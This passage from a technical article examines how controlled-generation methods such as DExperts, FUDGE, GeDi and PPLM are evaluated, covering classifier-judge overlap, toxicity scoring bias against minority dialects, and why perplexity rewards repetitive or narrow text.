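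Overlap can inflate scores, but its presence does not prove that it did, and some of the DExperts results are evidence against inflation. On neutral prompts, DExperts produced 94.5 per cent positive texts and GeDi 86.0 per cent. The labels that DExperts shared with the judge do not seem to explain this difference. GeDi's guiding model had learned from IMDB, and when Liu and colleagues retrained GeDi on SST-5 instead, its control became 1 to 2 per cent worse. Another baseline, GPT-2 trained further on the web documents that the judge had rated most positive, was linked even more closely to the judge but produced only 77.2 per cent positive texts.

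These comparisons don't rule out shared cues in DExperts itself. A direct test would be to have people label its outputs, then compare their labels with those of two classifiers, one trained on SST-5 and the other on unrelated material. If the SST-5 classifier overestimated success more than the other did, shared labels would be a likely reason.

In the DExperts test, Liu and colleagues also used the judging classifier to select the neutral prompts, keeping those for which it classified 12 or 13 of GPT-2's 25 continuations as positive. Unsteered GPT-2's score of 50.0 per cent on these prompts is therefore a result of the selection.

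### Held-out words and a couplet checker

FUDGE's topic score counts words that are related to the listed topic words but were not given to the systems, which helps keep the score separate from the steering signal. To find these words, Yang and Klein looked up each listed word's nearest neighbour in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. They skipped any neighbour that contained a listed word or was part of one, which excluded most plurals.

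Their tuning runs show what this safeguard prevents. In these runs, they used a fantasy topic and counted the listed words directly. Their simple weighted-decoding baseline gives listed words a bonus, and raising that bonus from 4 to 32 increased the count from 0.57 to 2.35 different listed words per output. Distinct-1 fell from 0.33 to 0.01 over the same range, so the outputs with the highest word count had almost no variety.

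On the held-out words, the same baseline scored 0.14 in the main test, below unsteered GPT-2 (0.22), PPLM (0.48) and FUDGE (0.59). But human raters judged 49 per cent of its outputs to be on topic, compared with 16 per cent for unsteered GPT-2 and 45 per cent for PPLM. Their judgement is reasonable, because a text that keeps repeating *planet* is in some sense about planets. The held-out test measures whether a system can go beyond its word list, which is not quite the same as staying on topic. A good passage about space also scores nothing if it uses none of the held-out words.

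By design, the couplet test scores FUDGE with the same rule-based checker whose verdicts its classifiers were trained to predict. The checker looks up syllables, stresses and rhymes in a pronouncing dictionary. FUDGE's lines passed for 44 per cent of the couplets, and Shakespeare's own lines passed for 45 per cent.

The checker fails Shakespeare mostly because it is strict. About a fifth of his lines contain a word missing from its dictionary, and others require pronouncing *flattery* with two syllables or accepting *one* and *alone* as a rhyme. Yang and Klein warn against taking the comparison seriously. The checker also doesn't test whether a line is any good. It passes FUDGE's "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." as a completion of Shakespeare's "And even thence thou wilt be stol'n, I fear". An advantage of a rule-based checker is that anyone can read its rules and predict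 its mistakes.

A system can also score high on an attribute while losing something the score doesn't measure. In the translation test, a baseline that rewrote finished translations in a formal style raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.96, but lost much of what the Spanish speakers meant. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, fell from 17.0 to 7.9. FUDGE raised formality only to 0.51, but its BLEU score was 18.0.

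### What remains after strong detoxification

Human ratings often confirm the direction of an effect that automatic scores show. Liu and colleagues showed raters 240 pairs of continuations from DExperts and GPT-2, and the raters chose DExperts as less toxic 10 per cent more often than they chose GPT-2. They also judged it less toxic than PPLM, GeDi and the baseline with further training.

Welbl and colleagues looked more closely at whether people agree with Perspective. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and tried to make it less toxic by filtering its training data, filtering its outputs, applying PPLM and combining these methods. For each setting they selected 300 continuations, oversampling those with high Perspective scores, and reweighted the ratings to correct for this. At least three people from a pool of 49 annotators rated each text. On average,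 the methods that lowered Perspective's scores also lowered the human toxicity ratings, and the methods ranked in largely the same order on both. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance.

The picture changed among the texts with the highest scores. Welbl and colleagues looked at continuations that Perspective had scored above 0.75 and found that, after strong detoxification, people considered most of them harmless. This can happen even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Let $\pi$ be the share of toxic texts, $s$ the share of toxic texts that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. Then

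$$\text{share of flagged texts that are toxic} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose, with invented values, that a classifier flags 80 per cent of toxic texts ($s = 0.8$) and 0.5 per cent of non-toxic ones ($f = 0.005$). If 4 per cent of a model's texts are toxic, 87 per cent of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 0.2 per cent, only 24 per cent of the flagged texts are toxic. Toxicity has then fallen by 95 per cent but the number of flagged texts by only 82 per cent, so the automatic score understates the improvement.

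Further reductions in the toxicity score can be misleading because most of the outputs still flagged are false alarms, and a new method can remove those by avoiding harmless texts that the classifier tends to flag. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2 per cent of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word *gay*. The combined methods had already brought the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 down to as little as 0.01, and Welbl and colleagues doubt that further reductions would make much difference to human readers.

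### The cost for minority groups

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured the harm done by this kind of avoidance. They applied PPLM, GeDi and further training on non-toxic comments to GPT-2 Medium, then computed each detoxified model's perplexity on tweets written by people. A higher perplexity means that the model has become worse at predicting such text. The tweets included matched pairs in African-American English and White-Aligned English, and 1,000 tweets with identity words such as *gay* or *Muslim*. For these comparisons, they used only tweets that Perspective had rated non-toxic.

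PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger control also widened the gap between dialects. Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's exponent $\omega$. Some of the general increase in perplexity is probably because the training data came from online comments rather than Twitter.

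Xu and colleagues also gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowd workers to compare the continuations with those of unsteered GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations were consistently lower in quality for African-American English. Workers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often with African-American English prompts as with White-Aligned ones.

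Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many truly toxic comments attack minorities and therefore mention them. A classifier trained on such comments learns to associate the dialect and the identity words with toxicity, and steering carries this association into the generated text.

Welbl and colleagues also found that filtering the training data worsened their models' predictions more on African-American English than on White-Aligned English, and more on sentences about actresses than on sentences about male actors. They compared Perspective with human raters by prompting the most heavily filtered model with tweets in both dialects. According to Perspective, the model's toxicity probability was 0.22 for African-American English and 0.14 for White-Aligned English. Human raters scored 100 samples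 for each dialect, giving average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

Even these measurements can miss serious harm, because filtering outputs barely affects the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Suppose a filter accepts text $x$ with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. Rescaling after the filter can only raise the probability of the texts it accepts, so the filtered model gives $x$ a probability $q(x)$ of at least $\varepsilon\,p(x)$. For a text of $n$ tokens, this means

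$$-\frac{1}{n}\log q(x) \;\leq\; -\frac{1}{n}\log p(x) + \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

A filter that discarded nine out of ten texts about women and kept everything else would raise the loss on a 100-token text about women by at most 0.023 per token, or about 2.3 per cent in perplexity.

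## Why does perplexity reward repetitive text?

Real text repeats itself, and language models learn to predict the repeats. If an article has mentioned Marta Kowalczyk, *Kowalczyk* will probably follow the next *Marta*, however rare the surname is elsewhere. Some components of a transformer, called *induction heads*, do this kind of copying. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes them as making token B more likely after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. This helps with names and set phrases. But when a faulty system writes the same sentence for the fifth time, the model scoring it also gives each word a high probability, so the text gets a low perplexity, which is taken as a sign of fluency.

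Suppose that an output has 20 tokens and the evaluator model gives each of them a probability of 1/30. Its perplexity is 30. The system then writes the same 20 tokens again, and because they are copies, the evaluator gives each a probability of 0.8. A copied token contributes a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, where an original contributes 30:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(30^{20} \times 1.25^{20}\right)^{1/40} = \sqrt{30 \times 1.25} \approx 6.1$$

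Perplexity has fallen by four fifths, even though the first half of the text is as hard to predict as before and the second half adds no new information. Two more copies would lower perplexity to 2.8.

Adding a token to the end of a text lowers its perplexity whenever the token's probability is above 1 divided by the text's current perplexity. If the perplexity is 30, any added token with a probability above 3.3 per cent improves the score, whether or not it improves the text.

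### Damaging good text on purpose

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, tested this on 2,786 passages from WikiText-2, a collection drawn from high-quality Wikipedia articles. They repeated the last few tokens of each passage and computed its perplexity with GPT-2 Large. Some of their results:

| Tokens repeated | Extra copies | Mean perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
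|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 412.0 | – |
| Last 1 | 1 | 235.4 | 70.2% |
| Last 1 | 3 | 87.8 | 24.6% |
| Last 1 | 9 | 36.5 | 0.5% |
| Last 5 | 1 | 50.2 | 39.2% |
| Last 10 | 1 | 35.7 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 | 12 | 4.8 | 0% |

Repeating the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times cut the mean perplexity from 412 to 4.8 and didn't raise it for any passage, even though a reader would consider every passage ruined.

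In the second row, repeating the last token once almost halved the mean perplexity, although perplexity rose in 70 per cent of the passages, as it should when a text is damaged. Both results are possible because a few extreme values dominate the mean. The standard deviation of the original perplexities was 3,546, more than eight times their mean.

Two invented passages show how this can happen. The first has three tokens and a perplexity of 10,000. Adding a token with a probability of 1/10 lowers its perplexity to about 1,780. The second has 80 tokens, a perplexity of 30 and a full stop at the end. Adding a second full stop with a probability of 1/1,000 raises its perplexity to 31.3. In a collection with many passages like the second and a few like the first, these additions would raise most of the perplexities but sharply lower the mean.

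A single repeated token usually raises GPT-2's perplexity. This effect disappears as the repeats accumulate, because each one makes the next more predictable. With nine extra copies of the last token, perplexity rose in only one passage in 200.

Repeating tokens also lengthens a text, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that length lowers perplexity by itself. They found that scores were unstable for texts under about 25 tokens and fairly stable above 100. Most of the texts under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000. In one of their examples, two sentences about the emperor Nero have perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 when scored separately, but 60.6 when scored together. If the first sentence has the same perplexity in both cases, the second must have fallen from 188 to about 40 because the first gave the evaluator context for predicting it. A system that writes longer outputs can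 therefore look more fluent. But length is unlikely to explain the fall to 4.8, since perplexity drops little as texts grow beyond 100 tokens.

Punctuation also affects perplexity. Removing only the final punctuation mark raised mean perplexity from 169 to 280 in a version of the test without the length filter. A full stop at the end of a sentence is often easy to predict, so removing it takes out a token that lowers perplexity. This could affect steering tests with a fixed token limit, which cuts many outputs off in mid-sentence. A system that finishes its sentences within the limit would have an advantage unrelated to its choice of words.

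### Why loops keep going

Language models produce this kind of repetition on their own. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods. They used the same model to compute perplexity. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens that occurred three or more times in a row.

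| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

A perplexity of 1.48 means that the typical token had a probability of 68 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in human text. Ranking the table by lowest perplexity would put beam search first and human text fourth. Holtzman and colleagues argue that a good decoding method should instead produce text with a perplexity close to that of human writing. They conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so natural text keeps moving to less probable but more informative words.

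The table also shows that perplexity is a poor way to detect loops. Greedy decoding and beam search had almost the same perplexity, but greedy decoding ended in loops two and a half times as often. Top-k sampling had about half the perplexity of human text, yet it hardly ever looped. Low perplexity may therefore come from repetition or from bland, predictable wording.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, investigated why language models get stuck repeating a sentence. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia text, gave it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of each token. For example, they compared the probability of *oranges* after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges . I love". A single earlier occurrence of the sentence raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of tokens. Further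 repetitions raised the probabilities until they levelled off. This happened even with sentences made of random tokens, although the probabilities rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with.

This helps explain why greedy decoding repeats itself more than sampling does. Greedy decoding picks probable words, which form the sentences that reinforce themselves fastest, and it never picks a less likely word that would break the repetition. Sampling starts with less probable sentences and sometimes draws a word that breaks the pattern, but it does not reliably prevent loops. When Holtzman and colleagues combined top-k sampling with a low temperature of 0.7, 8.86 per cent of passages ended in a loop.

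Researchers still disagree about where this tendency comes from. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts two explanations. One is that models repeat themselves because their training text is repetitive. In support of this, researchers have reduced repetition by blocking attention to repeated words during training. The other is that repetition comes from copying circuits such as induction heads, which themselves need repetition in the training text to develop. Human writing rarely repeats whole sentences consecutively, though. Xu, Liu and colleagues report that only 0.02 per cent of the sentences in their Wikipedia corpus repeat the one before.

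The evaluator model has the same tendency to repeat as the model that wrote the text. When GPT-2 XL scores text from GPT-2 Large, it is likely to assign a loop high probability for the same reasons that GPT-2 Large got stuck in it. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained a model not to repeat itself by showing it artificial loops and penalising it for predicting the next repeat. An evaluator trained this way might give loops a higher perplexity, but its scores would not be comparable with those in earlier papers.

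### Weighted decoding in the FUDGE paper

The topic test in the FUDGE paper clearly illustrates the problem. Yang and Klein compared FUDGE with their simple weighted-decoding baseline and with a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to write text containing a given word.

| System | Perplexity | Distinct-1 / 2 / 3 | Grammaticality | Human fluency, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 37.1 | 0.35 / 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.81 | 4.11 |
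| Simple weighted decoding | 33.8 | 0.16 / 0.42 / 0.55 | 0.59 | 2.50 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 24.9 | 0.29 / 0.70 / 0.88 | 0.74 | 3.95 |
| FUDGE | 40.7 | 0.34 / 0.75 / 0.91 | 0.79 | 4.16 to 4.30 |

The grammaticality score comes from a separate classifier. FUDGE has a range for fluency because raters compared it with each of the other systems in turn.

Simple weighted decoding has a lower perplexity than the model it steers, which suggests more fluent text, but human raters gave it 2.50 out of 5, by far the lowest rating in the test. One of its outputs on politics begins with a sentence about taxing imports, then repeats the word *imports* until it reaches the length limit. Another, on the military, is an ordinary customer review with no such loop. The mean perplexity of 33.8 includes both kinds of output. Yang and Klein write that the repetition is "ill-captured by perplexity".

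In their tuning runs, perplexity improved even as a larger bonus for listed words destroyed variety. Raising the bonus from 4 to 8 reduced perplexity from 34.7 to 14.5, and a bonus of 32 reduced it to 7.5. Over the same range, grammaticality fell from 0.79 to 0.41. Converting the bonuses to odds helps explain the collapse in variety between 4 and 8. A bonus of 4 multiplies a listed word's odds against unlisted words by about 55, which the context can often outweigh, but a bonus of 8 multiplies them by almost 3,000. Once a listed word has appeared, the model's tendency to copy earlier text makes that word even more likely to recur.

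The fine-tuned model's failure is milder and harder to notice. Its perplexity of 24.9 is the lowest in the table, which is a sign of departure from the base model as much as of fluency. Yang and Klein report that its output is also repetitive. They had trained it on text generated by GPT-2, which is more repetitive than natural language, and they suspect that the training amplified this. Using Transformer-XL as the evaluator does not expose the problem either. The weighted-decoding outputs had an enormous mean perplexity under Transformer-XL, but the fine-tuned model still had the lowest, at 27.7.

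Perplexity also penalises good text that is unusual. In the couplet test, Shakespeare's own lines had a perplexity of 333.8, compared with 44.3 for GPT-2's attempts. Yang and Klein note that their evaluator models were intended for more modern English.

### What distinct-n adds

Distinct-n detects repetition that perplexity misses. A loop that lowers perplexity also lowers distinct-n, because it adds words without adding new sequences. For simple weighted decoding, distinct-1 was less than half the base model's value, and distinct-3 fell from 0.92 to 0.55. Random words could raise distinct-n, but they would usually raise perplexity too, so it is useful to report both metrics.

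*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes a single score that increases with the square of distinct-2 and decreases with perplexity, so that repetitive text scores badly even when it is predictable. The exact formula can change how models rank, as it does with FUDGE's results. Dividing squared distinct-2 by perplexity gives 0.016 for unsteered GPT-2, 0.005 for simple weighted decoding and 0.020 for the fine-tuned model. This penalises the obvious loops but ranks the fine-tuned model above unsteered GPT-2, the model it came from. Dividing by the logarithm of perplexity instead ranks unsteered GPT-2 above the fine-tuned model, at 0.17 against 0.15. Reporting distinct-2 and perplexity separately avoids hiding this choice of formula.

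Papers on steering count distinct-n over a pool of outputs, so copies of the same text lower the score by adding to the word count without contributing new sequences. Research on diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text in parallel instead of writing from left to right, usually pairs perplexity with *unigram entropy*. This measures how evenly a single text spreads its words over different types, and researchers average it over the outputs. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that such a pair of averages can never require real variety. A system that only ever produces one or two texts can reach the best achievable combination of the two scores, because copying a high-scoring text does not change its score.

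Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, built a system that exploits the low perplexity of repeated text. It lists the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order of frequency, then starts again, and its output is the same every time. From the second cycle onwards, every token is a copy. Under GPT-2 Large, this list had a perplexity of 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text and better than the 20.7 of Plaid, a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its unigram entropy was 5.93, higher than the real text's 5.48, so the usual check for repetition would have missed it.

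Different kinds of errors can also cancel each other out when perplexity is averaged over a set of outputs. *Open CDLM* (2026) mixed 205 repetitive texts with 307 texts stitched together from unrelated passages, such as one that jumps from football to image editing. The repetitive texts had a perplexity of 4.14 and the stitched ones 22.16. The combined perplexity was 11.32, which was 25.3 per cent better than that of the reference texts, while average entropy changed by only 0.11 per cent. A steering method that produces some loops and some incoherent text could benefit in the same way. The distribution of perplexities, unlike the average, would show the two groups.

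### Newer models and evaluators

The problem persists with more capable evaluator models. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered four models, including Llama 3 8B, by changing their internal activations to make them mention topics such as yoga and coffee. They used Llama 3.1 8B both to compute perplexity and to rate the coherence of each output. Its coherence ratings correlated well with human ratings (0.71 to 0.94, depending on the steered model), but its perplexities did not follow its coherence ratings. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that repetition is the reason, and they did not consider the perplexity results meaningful. The same evaluator can thus rate repetitive text as incoherent and still give it low perplexity, because each next word is easy to predict.

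Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, using a larger evaluator, OLMo2-13B. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and three activation-steering methods on Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models, and had a 32-billion-parameter model rate the outputs' fluency. To check these ratings, they scored 1,200 outputs themselves without knowing which system had written them, and found substantial agreement. When activation steering successfully introduced a concept, fluency dropped sharply, at least partly because the outputs were repetitive.

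Macocco and colleagues found that the type-token ratio followed the fluency ratings more closely than perplexity did. They computed the ratio separately for each output and then averaged it, which is the same as computing distinct-1 on one text at a time. This measures only repetition within a text, whereas distinct-n over a larger pool is also affected by similarity between texts. However, Macocco and colleagues used nucleus sampling with $p = 0.6$, which may have made loops more common than in the older tests. Holtzman and colleagues had found that cutting off too much of the distribution makes sampling behave like greedy decoding.

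Perplexity sometimes rises along with repetition. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which also steers through activations, found that both got worse as the steering became too strong. Measures to protect fluency reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to roughly a third. Strong steering may first push the model towards words that do not fit, which raise perplexity, and then into a loop, which lowers it. Average perplexity would then depend on how much of each the outputs contain. Perplexity alone therefore cannot rule out loops when it rises or prove that the writing is better when it falls.

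### Short outputs leave little room for loops

Loops probably don't account for much of the perplexity scores in the DExperts tests, because the tests used nucleus sampling and limited outputs to 20 tokens. To meet Holtzman and colleagues' definition of a loop within that limit, a phrase could be no longer than six tokens and would have to start repeating almost at once.

For the same reason, these tests cannot show that a method is free of loops. In one example from *Learning to Break the Loop*, a model uses greedy decoding to continue an article about a lunar crater. Its first sentence, which is more than 20 words long, is about the crater's age. Its second gives the crater's location, and the model then repeats that sentence again and again. A 20-token limit would have cut the text off before the first sentence ended, and its perplexity and distinct-n scores would have looked like those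 of ordinary writing.

Loops of single words or short phrases can show up in shorter outputs than loops of whole sentences. Bhalla and colleagues generated only 30 tokens per output, and at the highest steering strengths every method they tested produced repetition, such as a sentence that ended in a long run of the word *initially*. A short test can therefore expose a method that breaks down immediately, but not one that gradually starts repeating whole sentences. Macocco and colleagues generated up to 100 tokens and found that extending the outputs to 300 made little difference to their comparisons, which gives some guidance on the length needed.

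## Does perplexity show how far a steered model has moved from the base model?

Text doesn't have to loop to get a low perplexity. A system that writes a narrower range of texts than the base model often gets one too, and this can hide how far steering has moved it. Write $p$ for the base model's distribution over texts and $q$ for the steered system's, and suppose for now that the base model also acts as the evaluator. The expected negative log-probability of a steered text is

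$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[-\ln p(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[-\ln q(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The *entropy* $H(q)$ measures how widely the system spreads its outputs, and is zero for a system that always writes the same text. The second term is the KL divergence from the base model. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens and exponentiating gives the perplexity. Steering can therefore raise the divergence and lower the entropy by the same amount, which leaves perplexity unchanged.

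*Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) applies this identity to diffusion language models. With the divergence held fixed, lowering the entropy by $\delta$ per token divides perplexity by $e^{\delta}$, so small changes in entropy matter. The paper compares three models at temperatures between 0.875 and 1. Changing the temperature within that range was enough to reverse the models' ranking by perplexity, although none of the outputs was obviously degenerate.

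Ordinary decoding can also lower perplexity while moving the output distribution away from the base model. In Holtzman and colleagues' test, switching from pure sampling to nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ lowered perplexity from 22.73 to 13.13. Nucleus sampling at this setting cuts off up to 5 per cent of the probability at each step, which adds at most $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05 per token, to the divergence. The logarithm of perplexity still fell by 0.55, because entropy fell by much more than divergence rose.

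### Four possible continuations

Suppose a prompt has four possible one-token continuations, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first lacks the wanted attribute and the other three have it. The table compares the base model with four other systems.

| System | Attribute score | Entropy | KL divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 0.94 | 0 | 2.56 |
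| Exact conditioning: each permitted continuation a third of the time | 100% | 1.10 | 1.20 | 10 |
| Always the same permitted continuation | 100% | 0 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Always the first continuation | 0% | 0 | 0.36 | 1.43 |
| The first continuation 70% of the time, the second 30% | 30% | 0.61 | 0.33 | 2.56 |

Exact conditioning is the goal of steering. The system in the row below it has the same perplexity of 10 and the same perfect attribute score, but it no longer writes two of the three permitted continuations. The system in the last row matches the base model on both measures but never writes the third or fourth continuation.

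The system with the best perplexity, 1.43, never produces the attribute. Franca and Tong prove more generally that, for texts of a fixed length, always writing an evaluator's most probable text gives the lowest possible perplexity under that evaluator. Even a perfect copy of the evaluator scores worse, unless the evaluator assigns every text the same probability.

Pynadath and colleagues point out that if one system has a lower perplexity and a higher entropy than another, its divergence from the evaluator must be lower. But $H(q)$ is the entropy of whole texts, and they estimate it from unigram entropy, assuming that the two entropies rank systems in the same order. Franca and Tong's repeating list of common tokens violates this assumption. Its true entropy is zero, but unigram entropy would place it closer to GPT-2 Large than the diffusion model Plaid is. A more direct approach is to estimate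 the divergence itself from samples, which is the subject of *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025).

### The cost of perfect control

Exact conditioning has a KL divergence of 1.20 in the table, so even ideal steering moves away from the base model. The size of the move depends only on how common the attribute is. For an attribute that a text either has or lacks, conditioning divides the probability of each permitted text by $p(a)$, the base model's chance of producing the attribute. The ratio of new to old probability is then the same for every permitted text:

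$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid a) \,\|\, p(x)\big) = \sum_x p(x \mid a) \ln \frac{p(x \mid a)}{p(x)} = \ln \frac{1}{p(a)} = -\ln p(a)$$

In the example, the divergence is $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$. It is 0.69 for an attribute that half of the base model's texts have, and 6.9 for one that one in a thousand have. No method with perfect control can stay closer to the base model. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper about storing the uncertain output of text-recognition software, proves that every other distribution over the permitted texts is at least as far from the original.

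A model can also become more accurate by moving away from the base model. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) studies the probability that language models assign to token sequences their tokenizer would never produce. Conditioning the model on valid sequences brings it closer to the true distribution by exactly $-\ln Z$, where $Z$ is the probability that the original model produces a valid sequence. The lower this probability is, the further conditioning moves the model and the more it improves.

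The effect on perplexity depends on length, because $-\ln p(a)$ is a single term for the whole text, while perplexity is calculated per token. For an attribute found in one text in a thousand, the term comes to 0.086 nats per token in an 80-token text and 0.35 in a 20-token text. If the entropy per token stays the same, perplexity rises by 9 per cent in the longer text and 41 per cent in the shorter one.

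FUDGE's couplets combine a rare attribute with short outputs. Their perplexity was 70.9, which is 1.6 times the 44.3 of unsteered GPT-2. GPT-2 met the requirements in none of 154 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about one in 150. At that rate, perfect control over a ten-token line would add 0.5 to the natural log of perplexity, multiplying perplexity by 1.65. The close match is partly luck, since FUDGE's lines passed the checker only 44 per cent of the time and the evaluator was GPT instead of the base model. Still, the rarity of the attribute could account for a rise of this size without any loss of quality. Yang and Klein offer a similar explanation for why FUDGE's couplets were slightly more varied than GPT-2's. They suggest that the difficult constraint may have forced FUDGE to use less probable regions of the base model's distribution.

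### Other evaluators and other averages

If the evaluator is not the base model but another model with distribution $r$, the identity becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[-\ln r(x)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, r)$$

The base model $p$ no longer appears in the formula. Perplexity now depends on how far the steered system departs from the evaluator, so the system can improve its score by moving towards the evaluator and away from the base model. If an evaluator gives the second of the four continuations a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, the base model's perplexity is 8.2. Exact conditioning lowers it to 5.2, and always writing the second continuation lowers it to 1.43. Steering now seems to improve fluency, although the systems are the same as before.

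Scoring text with the model that generated it avoids this mismatch. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) does this, and warns that the scores are meaningful only relative to each model's baseline. Even then, the score combines entropy and divergence.

The identity also requires averaging log-probabilities before exponentiating, as *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) does over all texts and tokens. *Partition Generative Modeling* (2025) instead defines a separate perplexity for each text, and FUDGE's scripts take the ordinary mean of such values. In the example with four continuations, this gives the base model a score of

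$$0.7 \times \frac{1}{0.7} + 3 \times 0.1 \times \frac{1}{0.1} = 4$$

instead of 2.56, while exact conditioning still scores 10. Its perplexity is therefore 2.5 times the base model's by one average and 3.9 times by the other. For one-token outputs, the ordinary mean of the base model's own perplexities is simply the number of tokens it could produce, however unequal their probabilities. A base model that wrote the first continuation 97 per cent of the time would also score 4, although its entropy would be much lower.

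### Shakespeare's perplexity

Human writing can also differ from what the evaluating model predicts. Yang and Klein scored the second lines of the couplets with GPT, Transformer-XL and a copy of GPT fine-tuned on generated Shakespearean language. The table shows the mean perplexities.

| Second lines by | GPT | Transformer-XL | GPT fine-tuned on Shakespearean language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 44.3 | 84.8 | 72.9 |
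| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 55.8 | 76.1 | 69.0 |
| PPLM | 60.8 | 111.5 | 120.0 |
| FUDGE | 70.9 | 137.5 | 96.2 |
| Shakespeare | 333.8 | 1,879.5 | 195.1 |

When GPT is the evaluator, Shakespeare's lines have 7.5 times the perplexity of lines from unsteered GPT-2. Fine-tuning the evaluator reduces this ratio to 2.7 by lowering the perplexity of Shakespeare's lines and raising that of GPT-2's. It also reverses the ranking of PPLM and FUDGE by perplexity. Since the lines didn't change, these differences reflect how closely each set resembles the evaluator's training text.

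This makes perplexity a poor guide whenever the target style is unusual. A system that wrote exactly like Shakespeare would come last in the table under all three evaluators, scoring much worse than one that ignored the target style and wrote plain modern sentences.

### Probability and human judgements of quality

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020), 146 crowd workers rated the quality of 100 texts that varied widely in their probability under the model. Average ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58, then fell. For a 30-token continuation, the length used in the paper's main experiment, this is a perplexity of about 7.

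For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons' start to a football season, a reasonable continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one that soon began to repeat the prompt had −14. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of ordinary samples were more probable than the turning point. Zhang and colleagues built a decoder that favoured probable texts but discarded any beyond that point. It still performed poorly in the human evaluation, so excluding the most probable texts was not enough to produce good text.

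Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose as an explanation that text seems dull when it carries too little information and is hard to process when it carries too much. Text that people find natural should therefore have a negative log-probability close to the entropy (average information content) of natural language. They tested this on English stories and news summaries, using models fine-tuned for each task, and collected ratings for over 3,000 examples. The human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the model's entropy, and texts within one standard deviation of it received significantly higher ratings than those outside.

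The test gives stronger evidence against highly predictable text than against surprising text, because the worst-rated outputs mostly had too little information and several of the decoding methods, including greedy and beam search, were designed to find probable text. Meister and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

This account fits professional fiction less well. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the beginnings of professionally written stories, including some from *The New Yorker*. Each model wrote a continuation as long as the writer's next sentence, then computed the perplexity of both. The writers' sentences typically had between 2.8 and 8.8 times the perplexity of the models' own. Even for models without instruction tuning, the ratio was between 3.2 and 4.1 on the *New Yorker* stories.

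Some of this gap is built into the comparison, as Sui acknowledges, because a model's own samples don't diverge from its distribution. But Meister and colleagues also scored human stories with the same model that generated the machine-written ones, and found that the surprisal of the human text was close to the model's entropy. One likely reason the results differ is that Meister and colleagues had fine-tuned their model on the collection the test stories came from, which would lead it to assign those stories higher probability.

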